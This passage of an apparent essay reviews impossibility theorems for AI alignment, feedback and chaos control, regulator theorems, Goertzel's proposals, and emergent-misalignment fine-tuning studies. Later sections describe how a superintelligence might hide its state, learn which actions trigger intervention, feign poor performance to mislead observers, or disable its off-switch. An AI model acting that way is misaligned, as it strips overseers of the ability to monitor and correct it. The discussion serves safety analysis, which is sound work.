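Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, answers that the difficulty remains even if machines are finite and always halt. He grants that people could in principle check any single finite machine. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can decide, for every rule, whether the rule holds in all finite structures, however large, so no general method can certify a design on every possible hardware configuration. As before, the lack of a general method doesn't rule out particular proofs, because people can prove that some rules hold in every finite structure.

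His argument about self-modification is more troubling. A superintelligence might rewrite its own code, and a safety certificate for the old version would not cover the new one. Gumbau Mezquita represents each rewrite as a function Φ, which takes one program and returns the next. He proves that for some choices of Φ, no procedure can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same after the next rewrite. He proves this by applying Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status". He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

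The theorem is sound, but it does not support such a strong conclusion. A program that is unsafe both before and after the rewrite also counts as keeping its status. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program is safe if it produces an answer for every input, and the rewrite deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The rewritten program is never safe, so anyone who knows that the original was safe can tell that the rewrite made it unsafe. But nobody can decide in general whether the original was safe.

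A different example supports part of his conclusion. In it, a program is safe if it gives a harmless answer to question 0, and each rewrite makes the new version answer question 0 the way the old one answered question 1. The old version always answers question 0 harmlessly, so it is safe. On question 1, it runs some program T and, if T stops, gives a harmless answer. The new version is therefore safe exactly when T stops, and knowing that the old version was safe doesn't help determine whether the new one is.

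So self-modification brings the obstacle back only for some kinds of rewrite. If every new version has to run behind Melo and colleagues' filter, the system can keep changing without ever producing an output the judge rejects. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted rewrites can avoid his theorem's result, though it also prevents some self-improvement. The theorem has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would leave the filter in place.

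He also argues that repeated testing cannot replace proof. Suppose testers try inputs 0 to t on version t of a system, and that version behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Every version then passes all its tests but is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim this is likely to happen by accident. The example requires the system's behaviour to match a test plan fixed in advance, and one surprise test on an input above t would expose the failure. Rare failures are much harder to catch, because a system that misbehaves on one input in a million would pass a thousand random tests about 99.9 per cent of the time.

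### Predicting every decision

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a much shorter proof by contradiction, based on Vinge's principle. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions would be as smart as it is, and by definition nobody is.

The argument works only for an unaided person who predicts every decision. If the system involves no randomness, an engineer could predict its decision by running a second copy on the same input, without becoming any smarter. People can also predict some of a system's decisions without being able to make the rest as well as it does. For example, a beginner can often tell that a chess program will recapture its opponent's queen. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, mark this proof as not rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman". They conclude that impossibility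 results of the halting-problem kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees.

Yampolskiy also concedes that unpredictability "does not imply that better-than-random statistical analysis is impossible". Such analysis is enough for steering. Suppose engineers cannot predict any action of either of two designs, but have good evidence that one leads to disaster 30 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Choosing the second cuts the risk by a third. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff making a similar point, that people may be able to choose among outcomes by choosing among designs.

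He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some of these grids can't be predicted exactly without running every step, yet a simpler rule can predict their large-scale behaviour. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would be predictable in the same way, and nobody has yet been able to collect statistics on one. Still, it fits Yampolskiy's conclusion that people can make AI safer even though they can never make it perfectly safe.

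### How long checking takes

Even a decidable question may take too long to answer. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that checking whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. One bad input proves a system unsafe, but nobody knows a fast general way to prove that there are none. Yao proves this by turning a logical formula into a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on inputs that make it false. The system is safe on every input only if every input makes the formula true, and checking that is a famously hard problem.

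Yao claims that the difficulty persists when people tolerate a few errors, and that powerful systems will need error rates of one in a billion or less. But for a system with m bits of input, his proof covers only error rates below 1 in 2^m. At 30 bits or more, one in a billion is above that limit, so the proof doesn't apply. With fewer bits, a computer can try every input. Yao also describes a system with a cryptographic trigger for catastrophe, which he says no efficient check could find. But the trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would miss it only about once in a million attempts.

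Yao has a better argument for worrying about the worst case. A capable system with bad aims may search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so a low average failure rate is not very reassuring.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used assumption about hard problems. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof checked by computer in the language Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. No result in this section explicitly assumes the hypothesis, and those of Alfonseca and colleagues and Yampolskiy don't depend on running times. Yao's result about perfect safety still rules out a general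 method that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size) unless P = NP, which remains an open question.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes an assumption that would have helped support two stronger claims. Yao presents the time needed for checking as growing exponentially, which does not follow from coNP-completeness alone. Gumbau Mezquita writes that some checks on finite systems have no sub-exponential procedure if P ≠ PSPACE, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. In practice the refutation may make little difference, because sub-exponential running times can still be enormous. For example, a running time that grows as 2^(n/log₂ n) comes to about 2^50,000 steps for a million variables.

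### A checker that refuses when it is unsure

The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues applies to a checker that must block every harmful program and allow every safe one. It does not rule out a checker that blocks every harmful program but also blocks some safe ones.

A checker could run each program in a sealed simulation, on the actual input the program will receive, for up to 1,000 steps. It would approve only programs that finished in that time without reaching the harmful routine.

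| Program | Harmful? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a weather report in 40 steps | no | approve |
| Reaches the harmful routine at step 10 | yes | refuse |
| HaltHarm, where T stops after 5,000 steps | yes | refuse |
| HaltHarm, where T never stops | no | refuse |
| Designs a vaccine in 2 million steps | no | refuse |

The checker always finishes and never approves a harmful program. It doesn't solve the halting problem, because it refuses HaltHarm whether T stops after 5,000 steps or never stops. Losing the safe version of HaltHarm doesn't matter, but the checker also refuses the vaccine program, which is the kind of program people want from a superintelligence. With a limit of ten million steps, the checker would approve the vaccine program, but some other safe program would still take too long. By the theorem, any checker that always finishes and never approves a harmful program must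 refuse some safe ones.

Other designs may reject fewer useful programs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses one in which the AI must supply a proof of safety before it acts. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but the AI can't take a safe action if the proof is too complex for the checker. He argues that checkers that reject well-behaved systems give no basis for trust, but that argument covers only checkers that watch a finite sample of behaviour. A checker that reads proofs can be trusted when it approves a system, even if it rejects many safe ones.

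The theorems don't establish what fraction of useful systems a checker would have to reject. It might be one in a million, but for a superintelligence acting in the real world it might be nearly all, because nobody knows how to prove that an ambitious plan will hurt no one. The system in the example was easy to check because the harmful routine was labeled and the simulation received the right input.

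People may also be tempted to ignore the checker when it refuses their systems. Suppose developers propose 100 systems, of which 10 are harmful, and the checker refuses those 10 along with 60 of the 90 safe ones. If the developers run a random half of the refused systems anyway, about five harmful systems run. If they get so annoyed that they stop using the checker, all ten run.

### What each result forbids

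A proof would rule out steering only if it showed that no intervention can lower the probability of the feared outcome. None of these proofs shows that, and none shows that any particular intervention works. In the table, a universal certifier is a procedure that judges every system correctly, and a lasting certificate remains valid however the system later rewrites itself.

| Result | Universal certifier | Lasting certificate | Exact prediction | Shift in the odds |
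|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | forbids | leaves open for particular systems | leaves open for particular systems | leaves open |
| Gumbau Mezquita | forbids | forbids a general method for some kinds of rewrite | leaves open for particular systems | leaves open |
| Yampolskiy | does not address | does not address | forbids for an unaided person predicting every decision | leaves open |
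| Yao | forbids a fast one for perfect safety, unless P = NP | does not address | does not address | leaves open |

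## Steering by feedback when forecasts fail

A heater on a timer runs from six to eight every morning, whatever the weather. The room gets too hot on a mild day and stays cold if somebody leaves a window open. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heater on whenever the room falls below, say, 19°C. It responds to the cold whatever the cause, so nobody has to forecast the weather or guess who will open a window.

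The timer is an example of open-loop steering, which means acting on a system without observing it. Closed-loop steering, or feedback, means observing a system repeatedly and acting on the observations. A developer who trains an AI system, releases it and never looks at it again is steering open-loop, while one who keeps watching and correcting it is using feedback. The impossibility proofs don't rule out either method.

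Feedback can correct an error only after it has begun, a weakness the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A thermostat in a water bath cannot detect that someone is about to put a cold flask in the water, so it reacts only once the water starts to cool. A regulator of this kind lets small errors happen and uses them to prevent large ones.

### How many moves a controller needs

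Ashby also asked how good a regulator could be. He treated regulation as a game in which a disturbance comes first, the regulator responds with a move, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose there are nine possible disturbances, and disturbance n leads to outcome n if the regulator does nothing. The regulator can do nothing or lower the outcome by one or two. It can turn disturbances 1, 2 and 3 into outcome 1, disturbances 4, 5 and 6 into outcome 4, and the rest into outcome 7. That leaves three outcomes, and no strategy can leave fewer.

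If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the regulator repeats the same move, then D disturbances and R moves leave at least D/R outcomes. This follows from counting, so no invention can get around it. Ashby called it the law of requisite variety. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, then V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(moves).

A superintelligence would have far more options than people have responses, which would make steering it very hard if people had to hold the outcome to one exact value. With nine disturbances, that takes nine moves. A regulator that only has to avoid outcome 9 needs just two moves, doing nothing for disturbances 1 to 8 and lowering the outcome by one for disturbance 9. It also has less to observe, since it only needs to know whether the disturbance is number 9.

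Survival is a goal of this easier kind. Ashby's example is a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse may end up in any posture, with two ears or one, and still be alive. To survive, it only has to stay within a large set of acceptable states.

How much easier this makes the task depends on how many outcomes are acceptable. If only outcome 1 is acceptable, avoiding disaster requires reaching that exact outcome, and the regulator needs all nine moves again. People who think almost any goal a superintelligence might have would lead to human extinction believe the real situation is like this, but the law can't be used to determine whether they are right.

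The environment can also reduce how much a regulator has to do. A tortoise's shell makes many bites and blows harmless without any response from the tortoise. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and subtracts a further term for it from the variety that reaches the outcome. It therefore rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs as many moves as there are disturbances. A bacterium can only vary how often it moves randomly, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Stored food and offline backups might similarly protect people against many attacks that nobody has foreseen.

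Ashby applied the law to Hitler's control over Germany and concluded that it amounted to "just 1 man-power", because one man can regulate only so many details. But Hitler did not have to regulate many details to start a war, so we can infer little from this limit about how much influence someone can have over a few very large outcomes.

### What an observation is worth

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much feedback can add to open-loop steering. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of them. Their bound is

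ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

Here ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty that a controller removes with feedback, ΔH(open) is the most it could remove without observing anything, and I is the information its observation gives about the state. Each bit of that information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Suppose a system starts in one of eight equally likely states, and a controller can take one of two actions.

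| Starting state | Action A leads to | Action B leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 or 8 | 4 | 2 |

Both actions merge the states in pairs. Without any observation, either action leaves four equally likely states, reducing the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2. Now suppose a sensor shows whether the starting state is in the lower half (1 to 4) or the upper half (5 to 8), which is one bit of information. The controller can take action A for the lower half and action B for the upper half, so the system always ends in state 1 or 2. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, the minimum the bound allows, since 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

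Touchette and Lloyd make clear in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that the open-loop term has to cover every possible starting distribution. For example, an action on a system with eight states might merge states 1 to 4 into one and leave the others alone. This removes 1 bit when all eight states are equally likely, but 2 bits if an observation has already shown that the state is one of the first four. The bound uses the larger figure. It covers only one round of observing and acting, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for repeated rounds.

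Feedback can reduce uncertainty about a system's final state without making the system safe. Suppose states 3 and 4 in the table are the feared ones. The system never ends in either when the sensor works, and does so half the time without the sensor. If someone secretly reverses the sensor, the controller picks the wrong action every time and the system always ends in state 3 or 4, but the remaining uncertainty is still 1 bit, the same as when the sensor works.

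Avoiding a feared state may require removing very little uncertainty. A controller has to remove all 3 bits of uncertainty to reach one chosen state out of eight, but it may need to remove only 3 − log₂ 7, or about 0.19 bits, to avoid one of them.

### Tiny nudges in a chaotic system

Chaotic systems are a good test of feedback because no intelligence can forecast them far ahead. A standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population that breeds and then runs short of food. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one. Next year's population is r·x·(1 − x), where r measures how fast the animals multiply. At r = 3.8, from almost any starting population, the numbers jump around without ever settling down.

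If the population ever reached exactly x* = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.737, it would stay there every year. Near this fixed point, each year multiplies any deviation by the slope of the map, r(1 − 2x*) = −1.8, so the population overshoots to the other side by a larger amount. A deviation of one millionth grows to about a tenth in 20 years. Someone who can measure the population to only six decimal places therefore can't forecast it much more than 20 years ahead.

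Suppose a gamekeeper can change r slightly each year by putting out more or less food. Near the fixed point, raising r by a small amount d raises next year's population by x*(1 − x*)d, or about 0.194d. Without a correction, next year's deviation would be about −1.8 times this year's. To cancel it, the keeper changes r by 1.8/0.194, or about 9.3, times this year's deviation. If x is 0.740, which is 0.003 too high, the keeper adds food to raise r from 3.8 to about 3.829, because too many animals this year would otherwise mean too few next year. Next year's population is then 0.7368, very close to the target, instead of 0.7311, and tiny corrections are enough from then on.

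Ott, Grebogi and Yorke introduced this method in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). They observed that a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable repeating patterns like this one, so a controller can choose the most useful and hold the system there. The controller can estimate the fixed point and the slopes from past measurements, without knowing the system's equations. They thought chaos could even be an advantage, because small nudges barely change what a stable system does.

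If the keeper can change r by at most 0.03, the method works only when the population is within about 0.003 of the fixed point, and the keeper has to wait until it happens to get that close. Ott and colleagues found that the average wait grows as the permitted nudge shrinks. A large random shock can also knock the system away from the fixed point, and then the keeper has to wait again. The method gives no protection during the wait, so it would be of little use if a disaster could happen then.

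Near the fixed point, any uncertainty about the population grows 1.8-fold each year, which adds log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. By Touchette and Lloyd's bound, the keeper therefore has to learn at least 0.85 bits a year to hold the population in place. Forecasting a hundred years ahead would take 85 extra bits at the start, which means measuring the population about 10²⁵ times more finely. Feedback needs as much information over the hundred years, but the keeper can collect it a little at a time.

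The keeper gets exactly the result they wanted from a population whose natural course nobody could forecast. This counts against the claim that controlling a system requires predicting it in detail. The keeper can predict the controlled population, but only because they are controlling it.

### Staying out of a region

The keeper was aiming for a point, but *Partial control of chaos* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2018) describes a way only to keep a system out of a bad region, which takes surprisingly little force. One of its examples is the Hénon map, a two-variable relative of the logistic map. At the paper's settings, almost every path wanders chaotically inside a square for a while, then leaves it and runs off to infinity. At each step a disturbance moves the state by up to 0.3, and the controller, after observing the effect, can push the state by up to 0.18. Although the controller can't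 cancel the largest disturbances, it can keep the state inside the square forever.

A computer works out beforehand which points are safe. It starts with the whole square and deletes every point from which some disturbance could carry the state too far for a push of 0.18 to return it to the square. It then repeats the test on the remaining points, now requiring that the push return the state to one of them. After 12 rounds there is nothing more to delete, and the points left are safe. The controller then only has to push the state to the nearest safe point, which is often much closer than the place the state would have reached without the disturbance. The path remains chaotic. If the maximum push were much below 0.18, no safe points would be left.

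Das (2015), in *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*, describes similar work on a model of three species that eat one another. The controller can prevent a species from dying out with less force than older methods need, even if an opponent chooses every disturbance to cause extinction. That is encouraging for steering a system that resists. But the controller has to know where each state leads in one step, and the disturbances need a fixed upper limit, and nobody knows either of these things about a superintelligence.

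AI Impacts argues that chaos limits what a superintelligence can do. Critics replied that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it without needing to plan every bounce. Chaos also lets a small push have a large effect. If the critics are right, a superintelligence could steer chaotic systems by feedback just as people can, and chaos would protect people much less than it first seems.

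The critics' argument holds only for an agent that keeps observing and acting on the system. An agent that acts only once soon loses track of the effects, and weaker controllers who are still watching may be able to undo them. People therefore have a reason to limit how often an AI system can observe and act on the world.

People can still be manipulated even if chaos in the brain makes some of their behaviour unpredictable, though it might be harder. A con artist doesn't need to forecast anyone's neurons, because he can watch his victim's face and change his story when it isn't working.

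### How much prediction steering needs

Feedback still needs some prediction. The gamekeeper had to know how this year's population and food supply would affect next year's population. If the keeper had got the direction wrong and taken food away when there were too many animals, each deviation would have grown 3.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold without feedback.

A theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to show that a good controller needs much more than this. Conant and Ashby judge a regulator by how little the outcome varies. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces outcome X and sometimes Y in the same situation. It could reduce the variation by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each situation, and the simplest optimal regulator also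 takes only one action in each situation. They call this fixed rule a model of the system.

That is a very weak sense of "model". A thermostat's rule, "heat below 19°C and otherwise don't", would count, although it contains nothing about walls or weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation would count. A regulator that reliably produces the worst possible outcome could also count as a success, because its outcomes don't vary. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) says the theorem does not show that the regulator reconstructs the system's variables internally. It offers a repaired version, in which a limit on how much information can pass through the regulator forces it to build a real model.

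Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. A goal can have up to n steps, such as fetching a key, opening a door and then finding an engineer. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

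√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent that does as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and 0.01 if it can handle 5,001.

The method makes the agent choose between two goals that it cannot achieve together. For example, an observer could let a robot choose between making a door open more than 60 times in 100 pushes and making it open 60 times or fewer. The robot's first move shows which goal it is pursuing, and repeating the choice with different numbers in place of 60 narrows down how likely the door is to open. An agent that does well on long goals must therefore have learned how its environment works, however its developers trained it. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent learned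 to handle longer goals, the model of the environment recovered from its choices became more accurate, even though the agent failed completely at some of those goals.

The result does not apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be inferred from its choices about how likely that action is to work. Similarly, a thermostat relies only on the fact that heating warms the room. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the related point that more complicated models need to capture only the properties that matter for their purpose. People who want to avoid one feared outcome could therefore manage with a much simpler model than a general agent needs. It would have to predict whether a lever raises or lowers the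 danger, and how soon.

Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a capable agent's model of the world and use it to make the agent safer. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when people would most need it. But the proof assumes the agent performs well on the goals an observer gives it. A superintelligence that understood the test could deliberately choose badly and leave people with a false model. The original proof also assumes the agent can see the whole state of its environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

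### When the system can respond

A superintelligence that could achieve long and varied goals would probably know a great deal about its surroundings, including the people trying to steer it. This knowledge would be the most important difference between a superintelligence and a room or an animal population in a simple equation, and it would create several problems.

The first is speed. Ashby's basic account of regulation assumes that the regulator acts faster than the system it regulates, as when the mouse reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) showed that when a chaotic system is at least as fast as its controller, the controller has to calculate each nudge one or more cycles ahead. This brings back the need for forecasts. If the gamekeeper's food arrives five years late, any error in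 measuring the population will have grown about 19-fold by then, and if it arrives 20 years late, more than 100,000-fold.

Controllers therefore have to predict a system's behavior at least as far ahead as their own reaction time. If the slow-thinking masters of Vinge's prisoner checked the house once every eight hours, the prisoner would have about 900 years to think between checks. People could use faster automatic controllers or require the system to wait for approval before acting, but requiring approval works only if the system complies.

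A system that understands its controllers can also learn and exploit their rules. Conant and Ashby assume that a system's statistics stay the same or change slowly, so a rule that worked last week will still work this week. But a superintelligence might discover which of its actions trigger an intervention and find a harmful one that doesn't. The controllers' past successes would then be weak evidence of how well the same rule would work in future.

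The system may also hide its state. Under Touchette and Lloyd's bound, feedback can do no better than open-loop steering if the observation carries no information. False information can be worse than none. In the table of eight states, a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time cuts the chance of a feared outcome from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, but a secretly reversed sensor raises it to 100 per cent. A system that behaves well until nobody can stop it would also give its controllers none of the small errors that feedback relies on, and the first large error might be irreversible.

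Finally, the system may resist. In the Hénon example, a push of 0.18 was enough because no disturbance was larger than 0.3. A superintelligence could increase the disturbance by gaining resources, or weaken the push by disabling its off-switch, until no safe states were left. Feedback therefore depends heavily on corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Feedback also works much better while the system is still slow and weak enough for people to notice a mistake and correct it.

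## Shaping the system's aims while it can still be shaped

People can influence a system's aims most easily before it is capable enough to resist them. Success would matter a great deal, because the more capable a system is, the more its risk depends on g, the probability that it has a goal people could live with. It is much less clear how anyone could raise g, or whether the change would last once the system became far more capable.

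### Nine ways to bias the odds

Goertzel and Pitt proposed their nine ways mainly with their open-source project, OpenCog, in mind. They gave up on a guarantee partly because of the obstacles to a formal proof and partly because they found it implausible that anyone could be very sure what beings far more capable than people would do. Goertzel had already given two more reasons in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, so it could fail when physicists revise their theories. He also suspected that a system needs some basic unpredictability to become highly intelligent on affordable hardware. GOLEM, his design for a machine that might be provably safe, needed far too much computing power to build.

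| Proposal | How it should help |
|---|---|
| Build in the capacity for ethical knowledge | The system can sense, practise and reason about ethics |
| Teach ethics in stages | Lessons match what the learner already understands |
| Create a stable hierarchy of goals | A few top goals govern much of what the system does |
| Keep early self-improvement slow | People can take part in each change |
| Link the system to the "Global Brain" (the internet and its users) | Many people teach it and contribute their values |
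| Build consensus between people who disagree | The values it receives are widely acceptable |
| Create a community of AIs | The others can restrain one that goes astray |
| Advance AI and the theory of its ethics together | Researchers can revise their ideas before the next step |
| Start early | Slower computers give the theory time to keep up |

An ethical upbringing requires a mind that can learn from it, and Goertzel and Pitt connect kinds of ethical knowledge with kinds of memory. A person may judge a case by recalling a similar one, feel someone else's distress, keep a habit of honesty without being able to explain it, or reason from a principle. Goertzel and Pitt want a machine to do all of these and to notice when a situation calls for ethical thought. In OpenCog, people would teach an AI-controlled character in a shared game world. The system would start with a bias towards seeking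 its teachers' approval, and they would praise or criticise its choices and explain why. The teachers would have to follow their own rules, or the system's memories of what they did would conflict with what they told it. One danger is that a system that seeks approval may learn what pleases its teachers, which isn't always what is right.

Goertzel and Pitt deliberately avoid modelling a machine's goal system on the human one. People drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and often abuse power when nobody can check them. A person who could outwit everyone else might abandon ethics altogether. Goertzel and Pitt would therefore give the machine one or more explicit top goals, let it work out subgoals, and have much of its activity serve these goals. One top goal would be to understand the others better, so that the machine could balance goals that conflict.

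One proposal for making a goal stable is to define it through a web of related concepts. If a system lost the goal of not hurting people, for example, its concepts of pain, consent and trust might still push its behaviour in much the same direction. The proposal's proponents concede that writing a goal into a system doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it. OpenCog's developers also hadn't tested the idea on goals meant to promote friendliness, where it mattered most. They had chosen the goals of its early characters, such as maintaining their energy and reducing uncertainty, for other reasons.

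Goertzel and Pitt propose slow self-improvement in response to the fear of a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from roughly human intelligence to vastly more in days or even minutes. They want a system to make as few changes to itself as possible in isolation, because they think it is less likely to develop in a bad direction the more that people and other AIs take part. They note that this is almost the opposite of containment. The approach works only if the system has a strong built-in motivation to consult others, so it can't make up for an upbringing that has already failed. In an online discussion of the nine ways, the person who posted the paper doubted that the approach would work if a hard takeoff followed immediately after the first such systems. A commenter observed that the advice to start early coincided with Goertzel's own interests.

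Someone also has to decide which values to teach. Yudkowsky suggested that software should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that people's wishes would converge, and would rather have people work this out themselves. They point to exercises in South Africa in which opponents explored possible futures together as apartheid was ending. Participants would aim for a blend of views in which each side recognises the essentials of its own. Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, goes further and would teach machines to negotiate instead of applying one fixed principle. Cox admits that a skilled negotiator can still be ruthless, as the Athenians were when they demanded that the weakly defended island of Melos surrender.

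Goertzel and Pitt can't estimate how much the nine ways would help, and they say that none of them is well understood. They also warn that any extrapolation from human history to a world of far more intelligent agents may be badly wrong. This uncertainty makes their proposal hard to refute or rely on.

### Minds drawn at random

Goertzel's critics at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) thought such efforts would almost certainly fail. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel recounts a 2010 exchange in a class he was helping to teach at Rutgers University. Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer from the institute, told the students that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she argued that a mind picked at random from all possible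 minds has practically no chance of being friendly.

Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that developers would choose friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise the system carefully. By his account, Salamon fell back on the much weaker claim that any risk of extinction calls for great caution. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, conceded in the dialogue that its members commonly held the stronger view but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

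This answers Salamon's argument, because the share of friendly minds among all possible minds doesn't determine their share among the minds people would build. One commenter on the dialogue pointed out that most possible arrangements of building materials are heaps of rubble, yet the world is full of skyscrapers. Builders, however, can test their materials and learn from earlier collapses.

The critics reply that developers who don't know where their design leads have no assurance that it will do better than a random draw. That is true, but it doesn't show that the chance of success is tiny. Careful design might also improve the odds greatly and still not improve them enough. Suppose one possible mind in a trillion is friendly. If careful design multiplies the odds of getting one by a billion, they are still only about one in a thousand. If it multiplies them by a trillion, they are even.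 Nobody can measure how rare friendly minds are or how much design improves the odds, so the argument about random minds can't settle the matter.

Kaj Sotala's 2012 draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, offers a better argument for pessimism because it starts from the carefully raised machine that Goertzel described. People can't fully define the concepts they use, and their behaviour fits many definitions. A machine without human instincts would therefore probably learn slightly different concepts, and people would struggle to detect the differences because they couldn't inspect the machine's concepts directly. Sotala thinks a system that was right about nearly everything but had a different concept of time might still destroy humanity.

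A commenter objected that a truly intelligent machine would work out what people had meant. Sotala answered that people understand why evolution made them hungry, but they don't consult evolution's purposes before feeling hungry. A machine could likewise understand its makers' intentions perfectly and have no motive to follow them. This is a good answer to the commenter, but it doesn't show that every small error in a concept leads to disaster. Most people manage to live with others whose concepts of fairness differ a good deal from theirs, though none of them has a superintelligence's power to act on the differences.

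Muehlhauser argued similarly in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) that what people want is "complex and fragile", so a powerful machine will almost certainly pursue something else. Goertzel had already rejected this premise in his 2010 essay, arguing that human values are probably quite robust because they have changed repeatedly over history and taken many forms. But all of those forms developed in human brains, so they are weak evidence of how far a machine's version could differ before people found the results unbearable.

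### "Mind children"

Goertzel returned to the dispute in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he grants that a random mind would probably not care about people. But he expects developers to create "mind children", which start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people. He thinks the outcome depends on things people can influence, such as a system's design, ownership and early work. In his view, systems that learn through work in education, medicine and science should turn out better than those built to maximise a company's profits. He again says that nothing can guarantee a good result.

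He also argues that intelligence and values are linked in practice, even if any combination is possible in theory. Mammals tend to be more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do. But mammals also raise their young, which could explain their compassion instead. A commenter on the 2012 dialogue noted that humans are friendlier than chimpanzees but less friendly than bonobos, which doesn't fit a simple link with intelligence.

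His other evidence is that developers can already influence the behaviour of large language models by training them. But he also thinks these models lack the design needed for human-level intelligence. If he is right, what works on them may not work on systems that reach that level. He is also a little unfair to his opponents, Yudkowsky and Soares. As a reader pointed out, they limit their prediction to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, and they don't claim that a beneficial one is impossible.

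### Narrow training, broad effects

Experiments on current models can at least show whether people can shape a system's behaviour without understanding it in detail. Much of this work uses fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave none. When the requests in the training examples said the insecure code was for a computer-security class, the effect almost vanished. The model had apparently learned from the intention behind the code as well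 as from the code itself.

Others have produced the effect with different material. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then pushed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a direction associated with honesty. This cut the rate to 24.2 per cent with one method and 20.8 per cent with another, removing at most about half of the misaligned answers. On a separate test of honesty, the same push overshot, raising the model's score well above its original level.

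Newer replications disagree about how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and it tended to be worse in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). The models usually learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90 per cent of the task performance. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was much smaller than the two affected models, so size can't be the whole explanation. The training data and how researchers measure misalignment probably matter too.

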